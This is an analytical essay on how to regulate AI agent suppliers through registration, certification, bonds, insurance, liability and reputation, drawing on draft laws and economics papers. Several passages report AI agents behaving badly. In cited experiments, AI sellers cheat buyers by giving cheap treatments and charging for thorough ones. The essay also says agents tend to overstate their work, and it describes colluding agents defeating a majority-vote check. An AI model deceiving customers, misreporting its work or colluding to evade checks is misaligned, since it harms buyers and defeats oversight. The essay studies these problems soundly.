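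Before an agent may use the interface, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. This requirement covers only the interface, so a provider that never registers may still sell its agent for work elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. An unregistered agent might therefore reach the same accounts that way if the platform failed to stop it.

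Under the draft, the FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days, but the draft doesn't settle whether the agent may use the interface in the meantime. If it may, the scheme is a register with an inspection afterwards, and entry costs about as much as filling in a form. If the provider has to wait, the scheme is much more like a licence. A supplier that expected to make 150,000 a year from platform users would lose about 74,000 if the evaluation took the full 180 days.

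Self-attestation also makes it easy for bad suppliers to enter the market. In the worked example, a bad agent that passes for a good one earns its supplier 80 more per sale. If buyers treated a place on the FTC's list as a sign of quality, and the FTC caught one false declaration in four, the penalty would have to exceed 320 per sale to make lying unprofitable. The draft helps, because the FTC could strike a provider off the register and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. The fine could therefore grow with the number of customers, but it would deter only suppliers that had the money to pay it.

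Providers could also get a certificate. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish their own standards and periodically check agents against them. A current certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its legal duties, which some supporters of voluntary certification favour in lawsuits. A body cannot qualify if a single agent provider or large platform owns it, controls it or supplies most of its revenue, but one funded entirely by ten large suppliers in equal shares would qualify. Its standard must "meet or exceed" the statutory duties, so it may be too strict but not too lax, and Leland would have expected the suppliers to favour strictness. The certificate is optional, however, so a supplier that failed an excessive standard could still register without it.

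The duties are demanding, and no contract can waive them. Among other things, an agent must protect the user's data and keep it out of advertising, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, follow the user's reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and record its actions in real time.

Nearly all of these duties protect the user, but the economic case for going beyond voluntary certification rests largely on harm to everyone else. The draft protects others less directly. Platforms may shut out agents that repeatedly help with fraud or other malicious activity, and a group of federal agencies would develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government. Anyone who supports the bill because of the Hugging Face break-in is relying on those provisions and on the platforms' own security rules, since the duties of loyalty to the user would have been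 irrelevant to that incident.

Platforms would keep some power over approval. Each would set privacy and security standards for agents, limited to what is necessary to deal with a threat, and could refuse an agent that didn't meet them. It would have to give reasons and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider would then have time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days in the draft, and could appeal. This procedure is fair for a single refusal, but a small supplier whose agent works across ten platforms might face ten sets of standards on top of its registration, and the platforms writing them may sell competing agents.

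The draft bill also requires people who run their own agents to register, because it counts them as providers even if they operate an agent for nobody else. A hobbyist who set up an agent to watch for cheap train tickets would need to register it with a federal agency and would owe themselves duties of care that they couldn't waive. This is a nuisance if registration takes a five-minute self-attestation, but if it takes a review, some people will give up and use a company's agent, which would work against the bill's aim of weakening large companies' hold on users.

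Approval also leaves open who pays when an approved agent gets something wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs much more than expected. The bill doesn't divide such losses among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider.

The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that Warner introduced the bill without co-sponsors and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The day he introduced it, Warner also announced the Secure AI Development Act, which comes closer to addressing the Hugging Face problem. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), it would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment.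 His office's summary puts the National Security Agency in charge of that testing, but lists no power to block a model that performs badly.

The EU already has a broader law of this type. Its AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and requires providers to show that these systems meet legal requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, before putting them on the market.

### How strict the standard should be

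*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a bargain very like the one in Warner's bill. A user, an agent supplier and a platform each invest in making the agent work on the platform before they divide the gains. The result depends on who can block the agent.

If the platform decides whether to admit an agent, it can wait until the user and the supplier have spent their money and then demand a bigger share. Expecting this, they invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the user decides, the platform has to admit the agent, so the threat disappears. But the supplier bears only part of the cost of a security failure, so it spends too little on preventing one. Under what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets a published risk standard and may refuse the others.

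The standard caps an agent's risk at K. In the model, that risk is 0.15/(1 + 2i), where i is the supplier's investment, so a supplier must invest at least (0.15/K − 1)/2 to meet the standard. Investing i costs 0.6i². Each reduction in risk therefore costs far more than the one before it.

| Risk ceiling | Investment needed | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.4 |
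| 0.02 | 3.25 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 7.00 | 29.4 |

A supplier with guaranteed access would invest 1.08 even without a ceiling, so a ceiling of 0.05 or higher produces the same outcome as user control. Meeting a ceiling of 0.01 would cost more than twice what the whole market produces, so no supplier would try, and the platform would go back to deciding. Certification does better only at standards between these extremes, so welfare rises and then falls as the standard tightens.

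Zhang and Xu put total welfare at 8.78 when the platform decides, 8.99 when the user decides and 9.86 under the best certification standard. The maximum, if all three parties invested the ideal amounts, is 10.90. The best standard closes a little under half of the gap between user control and that maximum.

These numbers come from assumed parameters, as Zhang and Xu stress, and don't describe any real platform. They are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the best standard, the supplier invests 1.96, which costs about 2.3 under the cost formula. Subtracting that from the reported output of 11.52 leaves about 9.2, which is less than the reported welfare of 9.86 even before subtracting the cost of the other two parties' investments. Recalculating welfare from the listed investments and parameters gives roughly 8.6, 8.8 and 9.6. The ranking is more reliable than the sizes because the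 order stays the same.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all of the gain comes from agents doing more useful work. Moving from user control to the best standard raises welfare by 0.87, but the expected cost of risk falls by only about 0.02, from 0.041 to 0.020. This happens because the paper models a single investment that makes an agent both more capable and safer, so a supplier forced to reduce risk also builds a better product. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. In practice, a supplier could spend its compliance budget on access controls and audit logs, which may well be worth having but don't make an agent better at tasks such as finding a cheap flight. A model with separate investments in safety and capability might show a much smaller benefit, unless the harm prevented was also much larger than the small risk assumed here.

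The model also assumes at first that the certifier measures risk perfectly. When Zhang and Xu add measurement error, a certifier that wants to be very sure an agent meets the standard has to require a measured risk below the official ceiling. A standard that seemed about right could then be too strict in practice. Some unsafe agents would still pass and some safe ones would fail, so the scheme would need monitoring after approval and a way to appeal. Zhang and Xu warn that a standard can become a barrier to entry if it is needlessly costly, opaque, or controlled by platforms without review.

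Suppliers also need a reason to apply for certification. In the model, the extra bargaining power it brings is worth one sixth of what the user and the agent could produce by working around the platform. That is about 0.42 with the assumed parameters and investments of 1 by both user and supplier. A fixed certification fee could easily cancel this gain. If it does, Zhang and Xu suggest that regulators might need to add subsidies, credits against liability or bonds.

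## The case for bonds, capital requirements and insurance

Certifiers and licensing authorities must define a good agent before they can test for one. Supporters of bonds, capital requirements and insurance think this is the hardest part, and would avoid it by making a supplier put money at risk before its agent starts work. The supplier would then decide how much testing it needs to do to keep that money. A supplier that knows its agent is error-prone will fix it or stay out of the market. The rule also doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, because a payment to the wrong person costs the same whichever model made it.

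A bond costs bad suppliers more than good ones because bad suppliers forfeit it more often, whereas a certifier charges both the same fee. The bond can also be used to compensate third parties whom the agent harms.

Somebody still has to define the harm and notice when it happens. This is fairly easy for an agent that moves money and much harder for one that gives legal advice.

### Suppliers with little to lose

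The usual threat against a careless supplier is a lawsuit, but this does little to deter a supplier that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and its supplier could halve that chance by spending 5,000 on extra checks. The checks would reduce the expected loss by 10,000, so they are worth buying. A supplier with 1,000,000 in assets would buy them, because a court could take the whole amount. A supplier with 100,000 can't lose more than that, so the checks would save it only 1,000 on average and it wouldn't buy them. It would need assets of 500,000 before the checks paid for themselves.

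The same problem keeps some agents in the market that shouldn't be there. If this agent earns 8,000 a year before any claims, it does more harm than good even with the checks, because the checks and the remaining expected losses total 15,000. But the supplier with 100,000 still makes an average of 6,000 a year from it.

Agent suppliers can easily end up in this position. Three people can run thousands of copies of an agent on rented computers while owning very little that a court could seize. They can also put each agent in a separate company and let that company fail.

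Shavell later compared two remedies, a minimum asset requirement and compulsory insurance. Either can make suppliers more careful, but an asset requirement also shuts out some people whose work is worth more than the harm it causes.

### How big a bond has to be

A bond deters cheating if the chance of detection times the bond is at least the gain from cheating. If a supplier could gain 1,000 by cheating and has a 10% chance of detection, the bond must be at least 10,000. A bond of that size equally deters a firm whose capital costs 5% and one whose capital costs 20%, but posting it costs the first firm 500 a year and the second 2,000.

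| Chance of detection | Bond needed to deter a gain of 1,000 | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Whether a bond is cheaper than a certificate also depends on how often buyers detect a bad agent. In the worked example, a bad agent that passed for a good one earned its supplier 80 more per sale. If buyers find out 40% of the time, a bond of 200 per sale removes that gain. Locking up 200 for a month costs less than 1 at 5% a year and about 3 at 20%, compared with 15 for the certificate. If buyers find out only 1% of the time, the bond has to be 8,000, which costs 33 a month at 5% and 133 at 20%. Both amounts exceed the 30 that everyone involved gains in total from the sale of a good agent. Bonds therefore suit work that something other than the agent can check, but do badly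 with credence goods, where buyers most need the help.

The cost also depends on how long the money stays locked up. If customers can confirm each job within a day, one bond can back 250 jobs a year, so a 10,000 bond costs only 2 per job for the firm paying 5% and 8 for the firm paying 20%. If a defect takes a year to show, the supplier needs a separate bond for every job it finishes in that year.

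A supplier with many jobs open at once needs a bigger bond. If a supplier with 50 open jobs and a single bond of 10,000 cheats on all of them, it gains 50,000 and can lose at most 10,000, even though somebody will almost certainly notice. A bond of about 50,300 would be enough if the supplier forfeited all of it the first time anyone caught the supplier cheating. That costs much less than 50 separate bonds, but a supplier could lose the whole bond over one honest mistake.

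Large bonds also give suppliers a reason to hide mistakes. A supplier that reports a failure forfeits 10,000 for certain, while one that keeps quiet has a 90% chance of keeping the money. Agents tend to overstate what they have done, so a bond scheme can't rely on reports from agents or their suppliers. Returning part of the bond to suppliers that report their failures would reduce the incentive to hide them.

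### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the US state that specialises in company law, may try a capital requirement. In mid-2026, a state committee proposed a bill that would let an AI agent run a company. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reported that the bill would probably reach the legislature in 2027. The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls such a company an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner and could operate only in a supervised trial, for up to 24 months. It could do business only with other organisations, not consumers.

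The owner must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum capital amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or very short-term securities. If the minimum were 100,000, an AIC with 150,000 in cash, no other assets and debts of 60,000 would hold enough cash but too few assets, because it would need more than 160,000 in total assets. The AIC must also be able to pay its bills on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

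The draft gives no figure or formula for the minimum and leaves Delaware's Secretary of State to set it. The amount matters because the supplier of the invoice agent needed 500,000 at stake before it would pay for the extra checks. A minimum of 50,000 would not make it any more careful.

Holding the cash costs less than posting a bond of the same size if the securities pay some interest. However, money the AIC has pledged as collateral doesn't count towards the minimum, so an AIC that also posted a bond for a customer would need separate cash for each. Insurance doesn't count either, although the AIC may buy it.

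The consequences of falling short are more complicated than they first appear. The owner keeps the basic shield that company owners usually have, and does not owe the AIC's debts merely because they own it. But they lose an additional protection. If the AIC had too little capital when it caused the harm, the injured party may argue that it was only the owner's instrument or agent, and that the owner should pay. The injured party still has to win that argument. (An owner who used the AIC for fraud is liable however much capital it had.)

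The owner also has to top up the capital, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Meanwhile, the AIC can't pay the owner any profits, and a creditor or the state can ask a court to dissolve the AIC.

The owner's duty to top up the AIC's assets could matter more than the shield against liability. Suppose an AIC with 200,000 in cash and a minimum of 100,000 loses a lawsuit for 1,000,000. Its assets now have to exceed 1,100,000, so on a literal reading the owner must put in more than 900,000. That would solve the judgment-proof problem as long as the owner had the money, but it would also leave the owner with little protection. Another clause, however, protects the owner from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide between the two. Jenkins notes that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether the AIC would protect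 its owner, and he objects that he can't see why anyone would want it to.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that companies run by AI agents are coming anyway. They say a recognised legal form would give injured parties somebody to sue, whereas a ban would push the business offshore. They want "capital tied to liability". Both have a stake in the proposal, since Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work on the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would set the minimum capital.

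Unlike a bond, an AIC's capital isn't set aside for victims. Suppliers, lenders and injured strangers would all have a claim on the same cash, and the state would first collect the AIC's unpaid $1,000 annual tax.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes backing individual jobs with money. Its Agentic Risk Standard specifies who holds the money at each step and what must happen before it moves.

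In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He agrees to a fee of $2 and pays it into escrow, which means that a third party holds the money until somebody has checked the work. (A $2 fee for changing $10 is terrible value, but the numbers are only there to show the steps.)

The $10 is harder to protect because the agent needs it before there is any work to check. An underwriter offers to cover it if Andy pays a $0.20 premium and the agent's supplier posts $1 as collateral. If Andy and the supplier accept, the agent receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. If the receipt is in order, the supplier gets its fee and its collateral back. If the $10 is lost in a way the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back from escrow and $10 from the underwriter, so he loses only the premium. The underwriter puts the supplier's forfeited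 $1 towards the payout.

If the supplier refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.

The underwriter loses $9 on each total loss, so a 20-cent premium breaks even if one job in 45 goes wrong. The collateral wouldn't deter a thief, because a supplier that ran off with the $10 would lose its $1 and miss out on its $2 fee, leaving it $7 ahead even if everyone found out immediately. Andy would still get his money back, but the underwriter would need another way to keep thieves out, such as refusing suppliers it can't identify and sue.

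More collateral lowers the premium. If an underwriter sees a 5% chance of losing the whole $1,000 on a job and holds $200 in collateral, it expects to lose 5% of the remaining $800, or $40. It then adds a percentage, called a loading, for its own costs and profit. A loading of 25% makes the premium $50.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs of this kind. Half involved less than about $55, the average chance of failure was 15%, and every failure lost the whole sum. Users estimated the risk by looking at a supplier's last 100 jobs, and bought cover if it cost less than the loss they expected. Riskier jobs required more collateral. The chance that a supplier agreed to post it fell steadily from 90% when the amount was tiny to 10% when it equalled the value of the job. After a refusal, half of the users went ahead without cover and half cancelled.

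With no loading and an underwriter that knew every risk exactly, 44.6% of users bought cover and user losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. With a 10% loading, it ended with a surplus of 3,419. With a 100% loading, only 12.6% of users bought cover and user losses fell by only 24%.

The number of failed jobs fell by between 12% and 23%, with no clear link to the loading. Failures fell because some jobs never happened. Hua and colleagues attribute the fall to deterrence, but each supplier in the simulation has a fixed chance of failing, regardless of how much of its money is at risk. If a job requires half its value as collateral and has a 20% chance of failing, the supplier refuses half the time and half of those refusals end in cancellation, so a quarter of such jobs are cancelled. Four out of five of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded, and none of the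 simulation's four measures counts them.

The simulation also assumes that suppliers are reluctant to post collateral, so it can't be used to estimate how many real suppliers would leave. Its results did depend on the design of the collateral rule. Across the rules Hua and colleagues tried, the share of users buying cover ranged from 10.6% to 30.1%, and the reduction in failed jobs ranged from 7% to 31%.

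In the simulation, an underwriter that misses every risk charges nothing, so 82% of users take the cover, and it ends up 67,483 in debt. User losses fell by as much as 91% when the underwriter badly underestimated risk, because the simulation lets a bankrupt underwriter go on paying claims. A real one would stop, and its customers would find that their insurer was judgment-proof. The figures on how such errors affect the number of failed jobs contradict each other, so they don't help. Hua and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is estimating risk, not moving the money.

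### AgentCity's stakes

The stakes needed to deter cheating grow quickly as jobs get bigger. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a marketplace on a public blockchain where agents with different owners bid for tasks. Each bidder posts a stake and loses some or all of it if the marketplace catches its agent cheating. The stake deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the stake times the share forfeited exceeds the profit from cheating.

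If an agent could steal $30,000 from a $100,000 task, had a 10% chance of being caught and would then forfeit its whole stake, the stake would have to exceed $300,000 to deter theft. Ruan and Zhang calculate a stake of about $376,000 for a high-risk task worth $100,000. Holding that stake for a year costs $18,800 if the annual cost of capital is 5%, and $75,200, or three quarters of the task's value, if it is 20%. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that only participants with cheap capital could afford it.

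Better detection would reduce the stake needed to deter cheating. In one of Ruan and Zhang's checks, three agents do the same work and two of them have to agree. If each honest agent has a 50% chance of spotting a subtle manipulation, two honest agents catch a lone cheat 75% of the time. But if two of the three conspire, they always outvote the honest one, so no stake is large enough to deter them. Ruan and Zhang also warn that the check gets weaker when all the agents run on the same model. This is a concern because most agents run on models from a few companies.

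Ruan and Zhang propose letting participants pool their stakes to make the cost manageable. If ten participants put up $37,600 each, smaller suppliers could more easily afford to take part, but each would have less to lose by cheating. With a 10% chance of detection, a member who cheats gains $30,000 and can expect to lose only $3,760 of its own money. The other nine stand to lose their stakes too, so they have a strong reason to choose their partners carefully and monitor them. It is unknown whether they would succeed, as Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots when they published and their main experiments were still in progress.

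### Turning a locked sum into a premium

A surety or an insurer can greatly reduce the amount of money locked up. Suppose 100 suppliers each need a bond of 10,000. If they all post their own money, they lock up 1,000,000. If about one supplier forfeits its bond each year, a surety can back all 100 bonds with a reserve of 100,000, enough to cover ten forfeits. If the surety's capital costs 5% a year, the reserve costs 5,000. The expected forfeit adds 10,000 and investigating the suppliers adds, say, another 10,000, so the total is 25,000 a year, or 250 per supplier. A supplier whose capital costs 20% a year would pay 2,000 a year to post the bond itself.

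Suppliers still have something to lose, because a surety that pays a claim can usually demand the money back from the supplier. That threat doesn't deter a supplier with no assets, so the surety may turn it away or ask for collateral, which would again require the supplier to lock up money.

An insurer normally can't recover a payout from the supplier it insures, so it has to influence the supplier through the premium. For the invoice agent, a premium that just covers expected losses is 20,000 a year without the extra checks and 10,000 with them. A supplier that has to buy full insurance will therefore spend 5,000 on the checks even if it owns almost nothing. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the supplier ran the checks. If it can't, every supplier pays the same premium and none has a reason to be careful. Shavell pointed out that insurance can then make matters worse, because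 a rich supplier no longer has to worry about lawsuits.

Insurers may also pay for safety measures that no single supplier would fund. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to care about that benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood does. An insurer that covers hundreds of agent suppliers might similarly pay for shared tests or a common record of accidents.

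The reserve of 100,000 was enough only because the suppliers failed independently. If 30 of them used the same model and a bad update made all their agents fail in the same week, the surety would owe 300,000. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of faulty products and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have very little historical data for pricing such an event.

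### What insurers cover and exclude

Many insurers are responding by reducing their coverage of AI losses. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered these losses because no clause excluded them, which Lyons says coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One, form CG4047, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, including systems that write code.

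Insurers and policyholders could spend years in court over whether a loss arose out of AI. If a shop's agent orders the wrong floor polish and a customer slips on it, the insurer will want to argue that the fall arose out of AI, and the shop that it arose out of the polish. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

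Accounts differ on how far the exclusions have spread. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that they were spreading through general and professional liability policies. The broker Willis found that during 2025 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers still didn't mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. The accounts may differ because professional liability insurers changed their policies faster than other insurers.

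Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, but an AI agent can send money to the wrong account using a password its owner gave it, without anyone breaking in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that agents raise new questions about when a cyber policy should pay.

Some insurers offer explicit cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that CFC has added AI wording to its technology, professional liability and cyber policies. AIUC also insures agents. Its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with help from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from silent cover that they have largely failed to price. AIUC would benefit if insurers believed this, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May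 Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* mentions industry figures who call the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Silent cover is less of a concern for customers than for insurers, because a silent policy may well pay a claim.

Better data on losses would settle some of this. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. To set a premium, though, an insurer also needs to know how many agents were running and how much each failure cost.

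Any law making insurance compulsory would have to take account of the state of the insurance market, because a supplier that insurers refused to cover would be shut out as surely as one denied a licence. Unlike a licensing authority, an insurer wouldn't have to publish its standard or hear an appeal. Insurers would also need some way to tell careful suppliers from careless ones. AIUC built its insurance business around its own standard, AIUC-1, from the start (Fortune, 2025). Insurance may therefore still require somebody to define quality, even if suppliers see only the resulting price.

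## The case for relying on liability and reputation

Supporters of liability and reputation would let anyone sell an agent, and would deal with bad agents afterwards. A customer whose agent pays the wrong person can sue the supplier, post a bad review and go elsewhere. A supplier whose agent does no harm pays no fee, waits for no approval and locks up no money. Avoiding these burdens matters most in a market that already works. In the earlier example where eight agents in ten were good, certificates cut the total gain from 260 to 140 without changing what anybody bought.

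Relying on courts also costs little when harm is rare. If one job in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the two sides a total of 5,000, lawsuits add an average of 5 to the cost of each job, compared with 15 for the certificate. If one job in 100 leads to such a lawsuit, they add 50.

### Friedman's argument against licensing

The best-known attack on licensing is in the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman observed that the pressure to license an occupation comes from people already in it, and rarely from customers it has cheated. Those same people then usually run the licensing board. He thought this was almost inevitable, because barbers care far more about the rules for barbers than their customers do. He quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licence holders. Gellhorn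 also found that none of 18 states studied in 1929 required barbers to attend barber college. A generation later, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of instruction.

Friedman proposed giving uninformed customers more information. If people know that a practitioner has no certificate and hire him anyway, he wrote, that is their business. Certificate holders can't charge much more than uncertified practitioners, because customers will switch if the price gap gets too wide. He also doubted that governments needed to do the certifying. A department store checks the goods it sells because customers will blame it for bad ones, and a software marketplace could do the same for agents. He acknowledged that customers who pay for a certifier's findings can pass them on for free, so the market may produce too few of them.

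Friedman made two concessions that matter for agents. He accepted that taxi drivers might have to register and display a number, so that a passenger who was robbed could identify the driver. He also accepted that harm to third parties could in principle justify a licence, though he still opposed licensing doctors because he thought it did more harm than good. If a doctor harms only his patient, that is between the two of them, but if he starts an epidemic, he harms people who never agreed to deal with him. Friedman's argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that books bad hotels than for one that breaks into strangers' computers.

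### How the loss of future custom keeps sellers honest

Friedman's shopkeeper is honest because he would lose customers if he cheated. Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that this threat is enough only if the seller charges more than its costs and the profits it would lose on future sales are worth more than what it gains by cheating.

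In the worked example, a good agent costs 70 to supply and a bad one costs 10, so a supplier that secretly delivers the bad one gains 60. Suppose the customer buys every month but leaves permanently after noticing a bad job, and the supplier's interest rate is 1% a month. A profit of m a month is worth 100m to the supplier. If the customer notices a share d of bad jobs, cheating once costs the supplier 100m × d on average. The supplier stays honest if this is at least 60, so m must be at least 0.6/d.

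| Share of bad jobs the customer notices | Profit per sale needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 70.6 |
| 10% | 6 | 76 |
| 2% | 30 | 100 |
| 1% | 60 | 130 |

A good agent is worth 100 to the buyer, so reputation stops working once customers notice fewer than one in 50 bad jobs. Above that detection rate, reputation can be cheaper than a certificate, but customers still pay for it through a price above cost.

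This high price should attract rivals, but they can't win buyers by cutting their price to cost. A sensible buyer wouldn't trust a supplier that has no profits to lose. Rivals can instead compete by spending money on things that would be worthless if they went out of business, such as advertising their name. Klein and Leffler concluded that heavy advertising is a sign that a firm will probably keep its promises. A new agent supplier may therefore face a large upfront cost even if no law or certifier imposes one.

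Courts and reputation each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. According to Rogerson (1981), a customer may have no practical threat of a lawsuit because suing can cost more than the loss, or because the contract may not describe the promised work precisely enough for a court to enforce. Both reasons apply to somebody whose agent did a mediocre job of a vague task for 20 dollars. But in a literature review comparing courts and reputation, the economist MacLeod found that repeat business is generally not the most efficient way to enforce a promise, and that better law and paying for results can often increase total output.

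### What a liability rule did in the laboratory

Two sets of experiments placed AI models in a market for credence goods. Both use the same game, in which four sellers set prices and four buyers each choose a seller or stay out. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and receives 10 if the seller solves it. Only the seller can see which kind it is. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and solves both. A buyer who stays out gets 1.6.

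With no rules, a selfish seller gives everybody the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one. Under the liability rule, the seller has to solve the problem but may still overcharge. Nobody sues in these experiments, so the rule is in effect enforced without cost or error.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) first ran single rounds of the game with about 300 human sellers and 300 human buyers. He then had about 200 people buy from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which he had instructed to maximise the seller's income.

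| Sellers | Rule | Buyers who chose a seller | Share of maximum income achieved | Income of four buyers | Income of four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | None | 66% | 61% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Humans | Liability | 78% | 84% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude | None | 44% | 37% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Claude | Liability | 78% | 84% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Even if everyone had stayed out, the market would have achieved 27% of the maximum, so AI sellers with no rules barely improved on having no market. Human sellers did better because most were honest even though cheating would have been profitable. The liability rule removed the difference between human and AI sellers. When Claude also played the buyers, all of them chose a seller under the liability rule, compared with none when there was no rule. A third rule, which stopped sellers from charging for a treatment they hadn't given, had little effect on either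 kind of seller.

The buyers got little of the improvement. Under the liability rule, Claude charged 8, which left each buyer with 2, or 0.4 more than they would have had by staying out.

A real court would also miss some cases. Suppose a seller charges 8 for a big problem and has to refund the 8 if the buyer wins in court. An honest seller makes 2. A seller that gives the cheap treatment makes 6 but loses 8 if the buyer wins, so honesty is at least as profitable only if cheated buyers win at least half the time. Buyers who can't judge the work would struggle to win that often.

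Erlei also tested a substitute for liability. Human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, such as maximising their own income or the total income of seller and buyer. With no liability rule, the market achieved 74% of the maximum when buyers could see the chosen objective and about 52% when they couldn't. Sellers that aimed for the highest total income took customers from the selfish ones. Erlei points out that selfish sellers would lie about their objective if nobody enforced disclosure, so somebody would have to check their claims. A real supplier would also have to know which objective its agent had actually learned.

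### What reputation did

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. They began with 600 single-round markets, in which sellers told to maximise their own income attracted no buyers without a liability rule and every buyer with one.

Erlei and Meub then ran games of 16 rounds, none of which included liability. In half the games, sellers kept the same names throughout, so buyers could avoid any that had cheated them. In the others, the names changed every round. When sellers maximised their own income and faced no rules, the market earned 9.75 a round with lasting names and about 15 without them. When sellers had no stated objective, the market earned about 20 with lasting names and 15 without. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation has ambiguous effects.

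The difference in the markets' income may be due to chance. The selfish sellers gave the cheap treatment to every customer with a big problem, whether or not the sellers had lasting names, so income depended on how many customers happened to have small problems. The reported prices and profits imply that about 69% of customers had small problems in the games without lasting names and 48% in the games with them, although the odds were supposed to be even. With an even split, both markets would have earned 10 or 11 a round.

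The sellers with no stated objective behaved a little better when buyers could recognise them, undertreating 87% of big problems instead of nearly all of them. With an even split of problems, this and a small rise in the number of buyers would have raised income from about 11 to 13 a round. So reputation probably helped slightly, but most of the cheating remained.

Reputation had so little effect because buyers mainly looked at prices. If a seller was cheap enough, they kept buying from it even after it had cheated them. Reputation didn't protect human players much better in an older version of the experiment, where sellers undertreated 64% of buyers' big problems with reputation and 73% without it.

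Supporters of reputation can fairly object that this was a weak version of it. Each buyer knew only its own history, but a real customer can read other people's reviews. The buyers also were not told never to return to a seller that had cheated them, an instruction a company could give its own buying agent.

### When competition makes suppliers check answers

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which suppliers buy answers from a large AI model, check them if they choose to, and resell them. Users can't see the checking, but they notice a wrong answer and leave for good. If suppliers place no value on future sales, none checks anything, no matter how many competitors there are. Competition then affects only which model they buy from and how much they charge.

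Suppliers check answers if future sales matter to them, for the reason Klein and Leffler gave. Competition pushes the price down until the profit is just large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppliers check more if a larger share of their users can't tolerate mistakes, so the model predicts more checking and higher prices in law and medicine than in entertainment.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, 20% of unchecked answers are wrong. A casual user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, while a demanding user gains 3 or loses 10. As the share of demanding users grows, checking effort rises until it levels off at 1.97. Iyidogan and Ozkes put the error rate at that level below 2%, but their formula, 0.2 × exp(−0.7 × 1.97), gives 5%.

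Their price formula gives about 0.87 at the same point. Of this, 0.05 pays for the AI's answer, 0.49 for checking and 0.33 for the profit that keeps the supplier honest. Checking seems to level off there because casual users gain almost nothing at that price, and every user in the economic model gets the same service. A supplier that served only lawyers could charge more and check more.

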